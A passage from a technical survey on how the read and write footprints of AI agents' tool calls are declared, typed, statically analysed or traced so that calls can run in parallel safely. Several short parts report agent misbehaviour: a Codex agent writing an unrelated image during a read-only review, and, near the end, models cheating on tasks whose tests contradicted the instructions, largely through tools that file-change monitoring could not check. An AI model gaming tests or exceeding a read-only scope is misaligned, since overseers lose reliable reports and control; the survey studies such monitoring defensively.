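If the four calls take 1, 2, 3 and 1 seconds, the turn takes 2 + 3 = 5 seconds instead of 7. But if the model had also moved a second event found by another search, the wildcard would give both updates the footprint `event:*`, and they would run one after the other even though they change different events.

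Footprints also don't record that the email should be sent only if the move succeeds, which the user probably cares about. Calls 3 and 4 are independent, so the email may go out before the move has succeeded. If the move then fails, Ana has received false news. A reference can't express this condition because it only passes a value from one call to another. To enforce the condition, the model has to wait for the result of the move and send the email in a later turn.

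The trace optimizer uses the same declarations on calls that have already run. It repeats five passes until none of them changes anything. Three of the passes, described earlier, remove repeated reads, merge calls into batches and pack calls into fewer turns. *Constant folding* removes a pure call whose answer was already available, such as resolving a date that the user gave in full. *Dead-call elimination* removes a read whose result neither a later call nor the final answer used.

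A call's effect type determines what each optimizer pass may change. The optimizer can remove pure calls and reads, but it removes writes and destructive calls only by merging several into one batch call, and it never moves them across the point where the user confirms. To decide whether a result was used, it looks for the same value in later arguments, which Kovalenko and Redchych acknowledge is a heuristic. For example, an agent may read in an email that a meeting is off and therefore do nothing. The read affected what the agent did, even though no value from the email appears in any later call.

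### Showing the labels to a model

By default, the model in EffectWorld receives a tool's name, description and arguments, and only the executor has access to the declarations. To see whether the labels would help the model itself, Kovalenko and Redchych trained versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the office tools and tested them in a simulated online shop with 17 tools that had not appeared in training.

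| Model | Unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds in 547 tasks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 7 |
| Trained without effect labels | 24 |
| Trained with effect labels in the tool descriptions | 19 |

Training without labels taught the model to confirm before using the office tools, but this did not carry over to the shop. The labels appeared to help a little, raising the share of purchases made after a confirmation from 32% to 50%, but the fall in violations was not statistically significant. The training with labels also renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated examples, so the labels may not explain even this small difference.

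In a broader test, *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) added effect labels to the function descriptions in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, and found no measurable change in any of eight models. The labels followed MCP's vocabulary, so the result is weak evidence about whether seeing actual footprints could help a model plan better. It does suggest that an operator who wants effect rules to hold should enforce them in the executor, which applies them whether or not the model follows them.

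### Footprints shared by several agents

CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system for agents working on the same state, also relies on declarations, because a call's effects can go beyond the resources it names. For instance, applying a configuration to a Kubernetes cluster sets off further changes as the cluster adjusts itself to match. Whoever registers a tool must state what the tool reads and writes, and whether each write is blind or a read-modify-write. CoAgent adds a node to its resource tree when a call first mentions a resource, and the node keeps the same identity for the rest of the session.

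A declaration is of little use if the agent can write a request that goes beyond it. CoAgent therefore gives each tool a *structured header*, a fixed template with named slots. The agent fills in the slots, and the framework ties each slot to a resource in the tree and assembles the request. For example, a tool that changes a service's version might have one slot for the service and one for the version. An agent that puts `geo` in the first slot can't add an instruction about a second service, because the framework writes the request. The template limits the request to the stated arguments, but it can't detect effects that the tool's author overlooked.

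CoAgent gives every agent a rank at the start and aims for the result the agents would have produced by running one after another in that order. It doesn't make them wait their turn, so a write from a lower-ranked agent may arrive after a higher-ranked agent has already written to the same resource. What happens next depends on the kind of write:

- If the higher-ranked agent's write was blind, its value would have replaced the late one anyway. CoAgent records the late write but leaves the resource alone.
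- If it was a read-modify-write, CoAgent undoes it, applies the late write, and then applies the higher-ranked one again.

In CoAgent, a reversible tool has one script that saves whatever an undo would need, a second that makes the change, and a third that reverses it. If the tool deletes a database, for example, the first script saves a copy. Emails and payments have no reverse script, so CoAgent refuses such a call until every lower-ranked agent has finished. When an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the higher-ranked agent, which decides what to repair.

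Lyu and colleagues compared this method with others on their ten pairs of clashing tasks. The table shows speed and token use relative to running the two agents one after the other.

| Method | Correct final states | Speed | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | Reference | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5× | Near 1× |
| Locking | Far above 13% | 1.04× | Substantially higher |
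| Abort and retry | Far above 13% | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | About 5% below the reference | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Locking gained almost nothing because agents read widely at the start and then hold many locks. The two agents got stuck waiting for each other an average of 0.81 times per run, and each time one had to undo its work and start again. Abort and retry, which lets both agents proceed and restarts one after a conflict, caused an average of 0.95 restarts per run. In the cluster task with the faulty service version, CoAgent finished in 32.8 seconds, compared with 53.1 for locking and 63.7 for abort and retry. Agent B changed one field of its trial copy and kept the rest.

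Locking, abort and retry, and CoAgent all used the same declarations, so the experiment compares ways of handling conflicts detected from the footprints and doesn't test whether the footprints were right. Lyu and colleagues used only one inexpensive model, and agents that conflict less often than these pairs would gain much less from any of these methods. The proof that CoAgent reaches a serial result assumes that every action on shared state stays inside its declared footprint.

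Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use declared resources to decide when changes become permanent. A small adapter around each tool works out the *scope* of a call, such as `fs:/repo/src/**` for everything under a source folder or `api:stripe:customer:cust_123` for one customer of a payment service. Atomix groups calls into transactions and gives each transaction a number e, called its epoch. For every resource r it also keeps a marker, frontier(r), which shows how far work on that resource has progressed. A transaction may commit only when

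frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r in its scope

If agent A has epoch 5 and agent B has epoch 6, and both touch the same customer, B cannot commit until A finishes. If they touch different customers, neither waits for the other. Atomix can hold back some changes, such as edits to local files, until the commit. Calls to remote services usually take effect at once, so Atomix runs a compensating action if the transaction fails. It requires explicit approval for irreversible calls.

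Mohammadi and colleagues report that Atomix always reached the correct final state in tests with two to eight agents making 50 operations each, while versions without the ordering never did. They did not compare it with ordinary locks on each resource, so the tests show that some ordering was necessary but not that this kind is the best. The method depends on the surrounding software to advance each marker only after earlier work has finished. If an agent hangs, later transactions on the same resource wait until a timeout.

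### Effect types for code that agents write

An agent can write a short program that makes several tool calls, instead of issuing them one at a time. A compiler can then check the agent's code as it would check a programmer's. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system in which the agent writes Haskell, a language whose types show whether a computation can have effects. The developer specifies the type that the agent's program must have. ELBA checks the program before running it, and if the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

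ELBA's simplest example is a calculator whose result must have the type `Int`, a whole number. A malicious user asks it to delete every file on the server and then compute a factorial. In Haskell, deleting files has the type `IO`, which covers all input and output, and one `IO` step gives the whole program the type `IO`. That doesn't match `Int`, so ELBA rejects the program before it runs. A program that passes the check can't read or change outside state, so it is independent of every tool call.

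The type `IO` is much less informative because it permits any file access or network traffic, so the conflict test has to treat it as the worst-case footprint. Zhou and colleagues therefore define narrower effect types. One of them, `RIO`, covers programs that can only open files through a special `Path` value. A program that receives the value `root` can read `root // "input.txt"` but cannot turn an arbitrary string into a path. When the program runs, the library follows any links and rejects paths that lead outside the `root` folder, which also prevents a common kind of aliasing. If two programs receive separate folders and have no other access, their footprints cannot overlap, whatever code the model writes.

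`Path` is a *capability*, a value that a program must hold before it can use a resource. Odersky, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use Scala 3, whose type system can track which capabilities a piece of code uses and enforce that part of a program has no side effects. They report that agents wrote such code with no significant loss in task performance, which matters because a stricter language would be of little use if models kept failing its checks.

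Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, designed a new language in which tools, agents and workflows all carry effects. A tool that reads a source file has this signature:

```
tool read_source(path: string) → string ![Repo.read]
```

The part in brackets limits which operations the tool may pass on to its caller. These limits combine when one function calls another, as in the calendar example. But `Repo.read` is the same for every path, so the signature alone doesn't show whether a call reads `config.yaml` or another file. EffectWorld's patterns are more precise here because the executor fills in the arguments at call time.

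ETAS also handles previews, where the workflow requests a change to a file but other code intercepts the write. The workflow's outward effects then exclude the write, which is right for the conflict test because the file stays the same. Tan and colleagues keep a separate summary of every operation requested, in order, including intercepted ones. The compiler can use this summary to check a rule such as "request approval before applying a patch", which a plain set of effects cannot express. When the compiler can't tell in advance whether the workflow follows the rule, a monitor checks the order while the program runs.

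A declaration has to cover more than the resource people have in mind, as one of the incidents behind their design shows. A user asked a Codex agent for a read-only review of some code. The agent left the repository unchanged, but it generated an unrelated image and saved it elsewhere on the disk, so the review's write set was not empty.

### An invitation left out

Calls 3, 4 and 5 of the office assistant's morning show both what declarations can do and how they fail. Suppose the authors declare the three tools as follows:

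| Tool | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| `find_events(week)` | `event:{week}/*` | nothing |
| `create_event(slot)` | nothing | `event:{week of slot}/{new id}`, `mail:sent` |
| `send_email(person)` | nothing | `mail:sent` |

The calendar server chooses the new event's identifier, so the executor doesn't know it before the call and uses a wildcard instead. `create_event` on Tuesday of week 10 therefore writes `event:week10/*`. That overlaps with what `find_events(week 10)` reads, so the executor correctly keeps the search before the booking, even though the event doesn't exist when the search runs. If the search had covered week 11, the two calls would have been independent.

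Calls 4 and 5 both write to `mail:sent`, so the invitation goes out before the email to Ana. Now suppose the author of `create_event` thought only about the calendar and left out `mail:sent`. The executor compares `event:week10/*` with `mail:sent`, finds no overlap, and treats the two calls as independent. If the assistant issues all three calls in one turn, the schedule changes:

| Declaration of `create_event` | First level | Second level | Third level |
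|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | `find_events` | `create_event` | `send_email` |
| Without the invitation | `find_events`, `send_email` | `create_event` | |

With the faulty declaration, Ana always receives the email before the invitation it refers to. The schedule is also one level shorter, so a developer who looked only at speed would take the mistake for an improvement.

EffectWorld classifies a call that reaches other people as destructive and requires the user's confirmation for it. Because the declaration omits the invitation, `create_event` looks like an ordinary write, and the assistant may invite people without asking. The omission can also cause the optimizer to remove a necessary read. Suppose the assistant lists the sent mail, creates the event, and lists the sent mail again to check that the invitation went out. The declaration shows no write to the mailbox between the two listings,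 so the optimizer removes the second as redundant. Replaying the shortened trace wouldn't expose the mistake, because the replay check covers the final state and tool errors, and removing a read changes neither.

### The work of declaring, and the shell

An unnecessary entry in a declaration makes calls wait, but a missing one can make their results wrong. The research assistant described in *MuninAI* (2026) nevertheless runs its tools in parallel by default, and eleven carry a flag that makes them run one at a time. Its developers argue that if someone forgets the flag on a tool that needs it, the next integration test will show a duplicate or lost write. If tools ran one at a time by default, forgetting to declare one safe to run in parallel would only slow the system down, and nobody would notice.

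That reasoning may suit a small team that controls all its tools and tests them together. But it works only if a test happens to run the two calls in the harmful order and someone checks the state that goes wrong. A test of the calendar would not reveal an email that arrived too early. *MuninAI* also describes the tools without the flag as read-only or idempotent, but idempotent writes can still conflict.

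In their EffectWorld paper, Kovalenko and Redchych say declarations take little effort, since each tool needs only an effect, a flag and its footprint patterns. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, they needed declarations for 128 functions that other people had written, and they describe writing these by hand as slow and error-prone. Both can be true, because a tool's author may already have its side effects in mind, while an outsider has to find them in the code.

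Some of the labels are also a matter of judgement. Two people and two language models independently decided which of the 49 functions that write are destructive, and all four agreed on 38. The people disagreed with the models on whether overwriting a file counts as deletion, whether removing an empty directory does, and whether filing a support ticket reaches other people. Kovalenko and Redchych had earlier labelled `mv`, which moves a file, as destructive, and they now cite that label as an error. Their final labels still count it as destructive, because one annotator did and they adopted the most cautious answer. Disagreements of this kind don't affect the conflict test, which for `mv` uses only the fact that it changes both the old path and the new one.

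Shell commands are the hardest case for declarations. `run_shell` accepts any command, so the only footprint that is correct for every call is the worst case. With that declaration, the six calls take six levels, as they did under the hints. Lyu and colleagues therefore exclude the shell from CoAgent and replace it with narrower tools, which a second language model writes on request.

A developer could do the same by hand by defining a tool called `run_tests` and declaring that it reads the source files and `config.yaml` and writes only to the build folder. That would restore the four-level schedule if the declaration is true. But the tests are programs that other people write. If someone later adds a test that contacts the calendar server, the footprint of `run_tests` changes while its name, arguments and declaration stay the same.

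## Finding effects by analysing a tool's source code

If a tool's source code is available, an analyser can derive the tool's effects from it. Rerunning the analyser whenever the code changes keeps the result current, whereas a hand-written declaration can go out of date. *Static analysis* derives effects without running the program, by considering every way it might run.

### Following every call

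The analysis starts at the tool's *entry point*, the function that the server runs when a call to that tool arrives. It finds every function that the entry point might call, then every function those might call, and so on. The result is a *call graph*. Some of its paths end in library functions that open files, contact other machines or start programs, and the analysis collects these. If Reach(h) is the set of functions that entry point h can lead to, and ℓ(f) is the set of effects on the label of library function f, then the tool's effects are at most

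E⁺(h) = ⋃ ℓ(f), taken over every f in Reach(h)

Effect types use the same union rule, but this analysis doesn't require the tool's author to write any types. The result is an upper bound only if the graph includes every possible call and the labels include every effect. An analysis that meets both conditions is *sound*.

*Know what your dependencies can do* describes Capslock, a working analyser of this kind that Google wrote for Go. Capslock reports capabilities such as FILES, NETWORK and EXEC (running another program). Like an effect type, its report covers every branch. Google's *Caveats*, a page on the analyser's limits, gives the example of a function that reads a file only when one of its arguments is true. Capslock reports file access even for a caller that always passes false.

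### Labelling library functions

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) labels the effects of library functions, such as Python's functions for writing a file and for sending a web request. Labelling operating system calls would be less precise, because the `write` system call sends data to a file, a network connection or another process, depending on what the program has opened. Library functions distinguish these kinds of effect. Most tools use a few popular libraries, which keeps the number of labels manageable. If a tool bypasses these libraries and makes a system call directly, the analyser has to reject the tool or assume a very broad effect.

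Someone still has to produce the labels. Harvey's *Measuring Least Privilege* describes an experimental version of Capslock for Rust. Its labels came from running the test suites of the Rust compiler and standard library and recording each function's system calls. The labels don't distinguish an `ioctl` call that changes the system's state from one that only checks whether output is going to a terminal. They can also miss effects that the tests never triggered, which would leave the upper bound incomplete. Harvey expects a production version to need human review of the library functions.

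### Finding where a tool begins

Before it can follow any calls, an analyser has to find each tool's entry point, and MCP servers have no single way of marking one. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, examined 100 Python projects and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript projects:

| How the server exposes its tools | Python | JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Declares each tool alongside its function | 54 | 30 |
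| Registers each tool through a separate interface | 1 | 14 |
| Sends all calls through one general handler | 13 | 44 |
| Other or mixed | 32 | 12 |

A general handler is one function that receives every call and uses the tool's name to choose which code to run. An analysis that starts from this function gives each tool the effects of all the tools on the server. This is a correct upper bound on each tool's effects, but a calendar search would count as sending email if the same server also had an email tool. An analysis that looks only for individually declared tools would find none on a server that uses a general handler.

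Hou and colleagues' analyser, MCP-BiFlow, matches each tool name a server publishes with the code that handles it. It recognises 10 ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of routing a call. It looks for vulnerabilities rather than footprints, in particular paths along which a caller's input reaches a dangerous operation. Switching off entry-point recovery reduced the number of confirmed findings from 424 to 287 in a set the researchers had reviewed by hand. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the analyser can still miss tools whose handlers the server generates at runtime.

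Reading the code can reveal effects that a tool's stated purpose doesn't suggest. In one confirmed case, a text-editing server has a command for viewing files that runs a shell to list the contents if the given path is a directory. The server puts the path into the shell command without adequate checks, so a caller can use a viewing tool to run arbitrary commands.

### The write_file tool

Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, use static analysis to decide whether an agent may make a particular call. Their main example is a tool whose description mentions only that it writes content to a file. The code does slightly more:

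```
write_file(path, content):
    send the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service
    write the content to the file at path
```

The metrics may be harmless in an open-source project but could leak information about a company's private code. The analyser summarises the tool in a *synopsis*, which lists the kinds of effect that each input can influence:

```
path     → file write
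content  → file write
content  → network write
```

The third line reveals the undisclosed step, because the metrics code eventually calls a standard library function that sends data over a network connection.

The server sends the synopsis to the client when they connect, and the client compares it with the user's policy before each call. The file path arrives only with the call, so an analysis done beforehand has to allow for every possible path and can report only that `write_file` may write any file. Suppose the policy allows file writes only inside the workspace folder and forbids network traffic while the agent is handling private code. The client would then have to refuse `write_file` even for the open-source project.

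To recover the lost precision, the tool's developer adds *fine-grained sandboxes*, which are thin wrappers around single operations such as writing a file. Each wrapper takes the client's limits for that call as an extra argument and rejects any path outside them. A single sandbox around the whole server would not be enough, because the server may be handling several requests with different limits at once.

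The developer might forget a wrapper or pass it the wrong limits, so a second pass of the analysis checks that effects go through wrappers and that no instruction could change the limits before they reach the wrapper. An unwrapped effect remains in the synopsis as an ordinary effect, and the client refuses the call unless the policy allows that effect without limits. If the developer wraps only the file write, `write_file` becomes usable on the open-source project, but the client still refuses it on the private one because of the metrics.

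Adam and colleagues designed the wrappers to enforce policies. Like ELBA's `Path` values, the wrappers could also keep two calls' footprints from overlapping, if they resolved links and limited reads as well as writes. A call that needed a file outside its limits would then fail instead of causing an unnoticed conflict.

The client also has to know that the server is running the code the analyser examined. *Remote attestation* can provide this assurance by using security hardware in the server, such as a Trusted Platform Module, to certify which program is running. Adam and colleagues consider attestation necessary for the full design but do not list it among the parts of their prototype. Attestation can't show what happens when an attested program sends a request to another company's service.

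### Results on a real server

The prototype analyses tools written in Rust. Adam and colleagues added the metrics step to an existing MCP server for software development, then tried the prototype on it. The prototype found that `write_file` could write anywhere on the disk, since the original code did not confine it to particular folders. It also found that a planning tool had no external effects, so a client could allow it under any policy.

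They then replayed recorded agent sessions in three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one. In the first, the agent saved a key in a project folder and edited a settings file elsewhere; in the harmful version, it chose the wrong folder. In the second, the agent worked on private code, and the harmful version had the tool send metrics. In the third, the agent published a project on GitHub, which contained a secret key in the harmful version.

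| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with fine-grained sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Static analysis alone failed on the intended version of the first scenario because it could not show that the writes would stay in the permitted places. The results show that the combined method can work, but the researchers chose the scenarios to illustrate the problem and assumed that a correct policy was available for every prompt. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often the method would succeed in ordinary use.

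### Any file, any address

The analysis is similarly imprecise for web requests. The prototype can restrict a tool to certain internet domains, but requests to read a post and to publish one may go to the same domain. For the office assistant, the source code of `create_event` would contain a request to the calendar service. If that service sends the invitation itself, the tool's code need not refer to the mailbox, and the analysis would then not add the missing `mail:sent` to a faulty declaration. It would still give a correct upper bound if "network" covered everything that remote services might change.

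Suppose the analyser has the source of the first five tools and distinguishes only local files from the network. `read_file` reads files and writes nothing. The calendar and mail tools use only the network, so they are independent of `read_file`, provided no remote service can change the local disk, as a file-syncing service could. `run_shell` may do anything. The analysis shows that three of the ten pairs are independent, compared with one under the hints and eight under the true footprints. It can't show that `find_events` and `send_email` are independent, because both use the network, although one touches the calendar and the other the mailbox.

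### Calls missing from the graph

The call graph can also be incomplete, because many languages let a program choose at run time which code to run. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a Java example that stores a class name in a variable, creates an object of that class and calls one of its methods. OPAL, a widely used analyser, handles only class names written directly into the step that creates the object, so it leaves the method call out of the graph without a warning.

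The CGRizz system compares static call graphs with the calls that programs make when run, and uses a language model to suggest why the analyser missed each missing call. If tests confirm the explanation, CGRizz keeps a warning that it has added to the analyser at the place responsible for the miss. On programs that were not used to develop them, the warnings flagged 74–92% of the unsoundness across three Java analysers. A client could assign the worst-case footprint to any tool that triggers a warning, but it would still be wrong about the cases that the warnings miss.

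Python has similar problems. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) used an analyser called Joern to build call graphs of two command-line programs, then ran the programs to check the graphs.

| Program | Functions the graph could not reach | Of these, functions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| asciinema | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r | 24 | 19 |

Many of the missing calls went through functions or classes that the program had passed around as values. Others were not written as calls in the code. For example, Python runs functions when it enters and leaves a `with` block, and reading an object's property can run one too. If `write_file` sent its metrics on leaving a `with` block, an analyser that missed that call would report no network access.

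Adding only four missing calls would have made 50 of asciinema's 113 functions reachable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose programs on which Joern disagreed with a graph made by hand, so the error rates are probably not typical. They also cite a broader study in which PyCG, another Python analyser, found only 49% of the calls that researchers observed in 39 projects. PyCG missed most of the others because it does not model calls on built-in types, and many of those calls probably have no outside effects.

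Even a perfect graph of the code in the tool's own language doesn't cover the code it calls in other languages or programs. Harvey's Rust analyser can't look inside the C library that Rust programs use to reach the operating system. For Go, Capslock reports native code, unresolved reflection and the launching of other programs as separate capabilities, so the user at least knows where the analysis stopped. It doesn't report certain *data races*, in which parts of a program access the same memory at the same time without coordination, although Google notes that these can cause arbitrary behaviour.

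The main difficulty in analysing `run_shell("make test")` is that it launches other programs. The analyser can find the function that starts the command, but the command's effects depend on `make`, the project's build file, the compiler and every test. The Brown prototype therefore handles such commands at run time by holding their file changes in temporary storage and checking them when the command ends.

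### Nine vulnerable servers

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) compared static and dynamic auditing in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*. They tested their program, mcp-sec-audit, on nine MCP servers that other developers had deliberately made vulnerable. The program's dynamic part runs a server in a container, sends it hostile inputs and records what it does.

| Servers | Detected by static analysis | Detected by dynamic analysis |
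|---|---|---|
| Python | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| JavaScript | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The static part scored zero on JavaScript because it did not support the language. Even for Python, it searches for suspicious keywords and patterns instead of building a call graph, so its result doesn't measure how well the method described here works. Two Python servers are also too few to measure a detection rate, because a method that catches only half of such servers would catch both a quarter of the time.

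The dynamic result is hard to interpret too. All nine servers were vulnerable, so a program that flagged every server would also have scored nine out of nine. Five of the JavaScript servers had different flaws but received the same risk score, 60.7, so the monitor may have reacted to something they had in common, such as their start-up behaviour. Flagging a server also required only some evidence of risk, whereas a footprint must include every resource that a call could touch.

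Dynamic auditing also requires a server that starts. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, tried to start 7,222 local open-source MCP servers. They succeeded with 86.3% of those written in Python and 72.7% of those that run on Node, but only 11.9% of those written in Rust. Yet they could not rely on source code alone. Their scan of a tool called `git_add` showed that it passes a list of files to a library named GitPython, but not what the library does with the files. The team had to run the tools to find out whether they could expose files outside the project.

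## System-call tracing and before-and-after comparison in a sandbox

Source-code analysis couldn't establish the limits of what `make test` reads and writes, because the command starts other programs. An observer can run the command and record what those programs do. This works for any language, even without the source, because an ordinary program can open a file or contact another machine only by making a *system call*, a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. On Linux, for example, `openat` opens a file, `renameat` renames one, `connect` opens a network connection and `execve` runs a program. A log of these requests shows which local resources a tool call touched.

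### Recording system calls

A recorder can collect them in several places:

- *ptrace* is a Linux interface for debuggers. The kernel pauses a program at each system call, and the tracer reads the arguments and the result before letting the program continue. The pauses take time.
- *Library injection* replaces functions in the C library, through which most programs make their system calls, with versions that also keep a log. This is faster, but it misses programs that make system calls directly, as Go programs typically do, and programs that carry their own copy of the library.
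- *eBPF* programs run inside the kernel at predefined points, or hooks. The kernel first checks that such a program will finish and will access memory safely. As *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains, the hook determines what the program can observe or control, so some eBPF programs can also block an operation.
- A *file-system layer* sits between programs and the disk and receives every request for a file in the folders it covers. It doesn't receive network traffic.

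*Riker* (Curtsinger and Barowy, 2022) combines the first two methods to build software from source and work out what each step depends on. Only 75 system calls matter for this, and a filter in the kernel lets the others through without pausing the build. An injected library records most of the relevant calls, and ptrace catches the rest. When Riker built memcached, a caching server, the library handled 95% of the calls, which cut the added time from 16.9% to 7.8%.

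### From a trace to a footprint

A raw trace can be long. Riker's processed records ranged from 2 MB for a build of about one second to 264 MB for a build of 77 minutes. The following steps reduce a trace to a read set R and a write set W:

1. Start with the process that carries out the tool call, and include every process that it or its descendants start.
2. Turn each file reference into a full path. This requires keeping track of each process's current folder and open files, and following links.
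3. Count opening a file for reading, running it, or asking for its size or modification time as a read. Count creating, changing or deleting a file as a write. A rename writes both the old path and the new one.
4. Count a directory listing as a read of the whole pattern, such as `src/*`.
5. Count a failed lookup as a read of the missing file.
6. Record the address of every network connection, and assume that the call may have read and written whatever lies behind it.
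7. Drop temporary files that the call created for itself and deleted again, provided no other program could have used them.
8. Take the union of the reads and the union of the writes over all the processes.

The second step, resolving aliases, can be slow. On Windows, the same system library may appear in a trace with different capitalisation or under an abbreviated name. Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt (2020), in *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies*, found that translating such names was the largest part of their build system's own overhead on Windows, apart from the tracing.

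Failed lookups matter even for ordinary commands. When someone types `gcc`, the shell may look in the user's personal program folder before it finds the compiler in a system folder. If a later call puts a program named `gcc` in the personal folder, the same command will run that program instead. Curtsinger and Barowy call this dependency on something's absence an *anti-dependency*.

Here is part of what a trace of `make test` might contain, with the entries that follow from it:

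| Program | Event | Footprint entry |
|---|---|---|
| `make` | Opens `Makefile` | Reads `Makefile` |
| `make` | Lists the folder `src` | Reads `src/*` |
| `make` | Asks when `build/main.o` last changed, but the file doesn't exist | Reads `build/main.o` as absent |
| Compiler | Opens `src/main.c` | Already in `src/*` |
| Compiler | Writes a uniquely named temporary file, which the assembler reads and the compiler then deletes | None |
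| Assembler | Creates `build/main.o` | Writes `build/main.o` |
| Linker | Creates `build/tests` | Writes `build/tests` |
| `build/tests` | Looks for `config.local.yaml`, which doesn't exist | Reads `config.local.yaml` as absent |
| `build/tests` | Opens `config.yaml` | Reads `config.yaml` |

The result agrees with the footprint given at the start, but adds the build file, the missing settings file, and the compiler and system libraries, whose reads the table leaves out. None of the assistant's other calls is known to write these, so the additions cause no new conflicts. A call that created `config.local.yaml` would conflict with this command, though nothing in the command suggests that conflict.

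How a program opens a file also helps identify blind writes. Curtsinger and Barowy found that the compiler `gcc` reuses one temporary file for several source files, but empties it each time before writing. Later compilations therefore don't depend on what earlier ones left there.

### `git status` and the index

`git status`, which lists what has changed in a project, can write to disk even though users think of it as a read. Git keeps an *index*, which stores details such as modification times for the files it tracks. According to Git's documentation, `git status` refreshes the index by default and writes the result to disk so that later programs don't have to repeat the work.

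A trace of `git status` would show reads of the index, the tracked files' details and the project's folders. When the index needs updating, the trace would also show Git creating `.git/index.lock` and renaming it to `.git/index`. The write set then contains the index, so the conflict test separates `git status` from every other call that uses the index.

This conflict can make commands fail. Background tools such as editors run `git status` repeatedly, and it holds a lock while it writes. `git status` skips the update if it can't get the lock, but other commands don't wait for it to finish, so a user's own command may fail. Git's developers therefore added the option `--no-optional-locks`, which suppresses the write. The Git mailing list's *describe and diff* (2025) discusses whether commands refresh the index for correctness or only for speed. `git status` needs the refreshed values to give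 a correct answer, but it doesn't need to save them. An agent's tool could use the option to remove the index from W.

### Conflicts between build commands

Software builds are a good test of tracing because they run many commands that share files. *A Model for Detecting Faults in Build Specifications* (2020) reports that developers often can't predict what build operations do to the file system or how the operations interact. According to Curtsinger and Barowy, the paper found serious errors in the build instructions of more than two-thirds of the open-source programs analysed.

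Rattle, a build system by Spall and colleagues, needs no hand-written dependencies. The developer lists the commands in an order that works, and Rattle traces each one. It reports a *hazard* if a command writes a file that an earlier command read or wrote. A command may read a file that an earlier one wrote, since build steps normally pass results this way.

*Forward Build Systems, Formally* (2022) describes how the build system Rattle gains parallelism by starting commands from the previous build early if their earlier traces suggest no conflict. Rattle traces these commands again as they run. If one of them writes a file that another command then reads too soon, Rattle restarts the whole build without starting any commands early.

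Spall and colleagues give a semi-formal proof that a reordered or parallel build with no hazards leaves the same files as a build run in the original order. The proof assumes that the commands are deterministic and that the tracer reports every file they touch. The tracer doesn't report when a command touched a file, so Rattle also requires any command that writes a file to finish before another command starts that reads it.

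An agent could use earlier traces in the same way to predict conflicts, but it couldn't always recover from a wrong guess. A build can usually start again because its commands regenerate their outputs, but Spall and colleagues note that restarting doesn't restore a source file that an early command has changed. A restart also can't recall an email. Traces of earlier runs may justify starting a compilation early, but they're a weak basis for making an irreversible call early.

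Rattle's traces exposed a real conflict in the build of FSATrace, the program Rattle uses for tracing. The build compiled `shm.c` twice with different options, and both compilations wrote to `shm.d`. An unlucky parallel build could have corrupted that file. In another project, many commands read and wrote some of the same lock files without affecting one another's results. Spall and colleagues had to exclude those files by hand, because tracing doesn't show which writes matter to the user.

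Rattle also misses conflicts because it tracks only files. Curtsinger and Barowy give the example of a script that compiles a program, creates a folder and moves the program into it. If the source changes, Rattle leaves the recompiled program in the original folder and the old version in the folder the script created. Riker handles this case because it also records directories, links, pipes, sockets and failed lookups.

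Curtsinger and Barowy used Riker to build 14 software packages. For six of them, they also built 100 successive changes from the project's history, rerunning only the affected commands. All 14 packages passed the same tests as they did with their usual build systems. This is good evidence that Riker seldom misses a dependency that matters, although a missed one could still affect something the tests don't check.

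| Build | Recording method | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Rattle, FSATrace on Linux | Library injection | 7%, including 5 percentage points for tracing |
| Rattle, FSATrace on Windows | Interception of Windows system functions | 46%, including 21 percentage points for tracing |
| Riker, median of 14 packages | ptrace and library injection | 8.8% |
| Riker, LLVM with one worker | ptrace and library injection | 4.0% |
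| Riker, LLVM with four workers | ptrace and library injection | 22.2% |

Riker caused a larger slowdown in the parallel build of LLVM, a large compiler project, partly because it probably kept one processor core busy waiting for events. Overhead was highest for projects that build many small programs instead of one large one. For an agent, the delay is probably minor compared with the time the model takes to write its next call.

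### Comparing state before and after a call

An observer who only needs to know what a call changed can compare the state before and after it. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) does this for a coding agent. Before each shell command, the model must declare the type of action and the reason for it. The software around the model then computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of every file in the project folder, runs the command, computes the hashes again and records the differences. If the model declared a read-only action and a file changed, the declaration was false. The text of the command can't prove whether a file changed, because `rm` changes nothing if the file is missing and a Python script can write a file without any obvious sign in the command.

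The file comparison caught little in Bobadilla and colleagues' main experiment. They gave two models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, and the models cheated in 49 runs. The comparison contradicted the declared action in three of them. In many of the others, the models cheated through the file-editing tools, where the software assigns the type of action, so the model makes no claim that a comparison could refute. The models disclosed the cheating in their stated reasons in 44 runs, including those three. The experiment was about dishonesty, so it doesn't measure how well the comparison finds ordinary writes.

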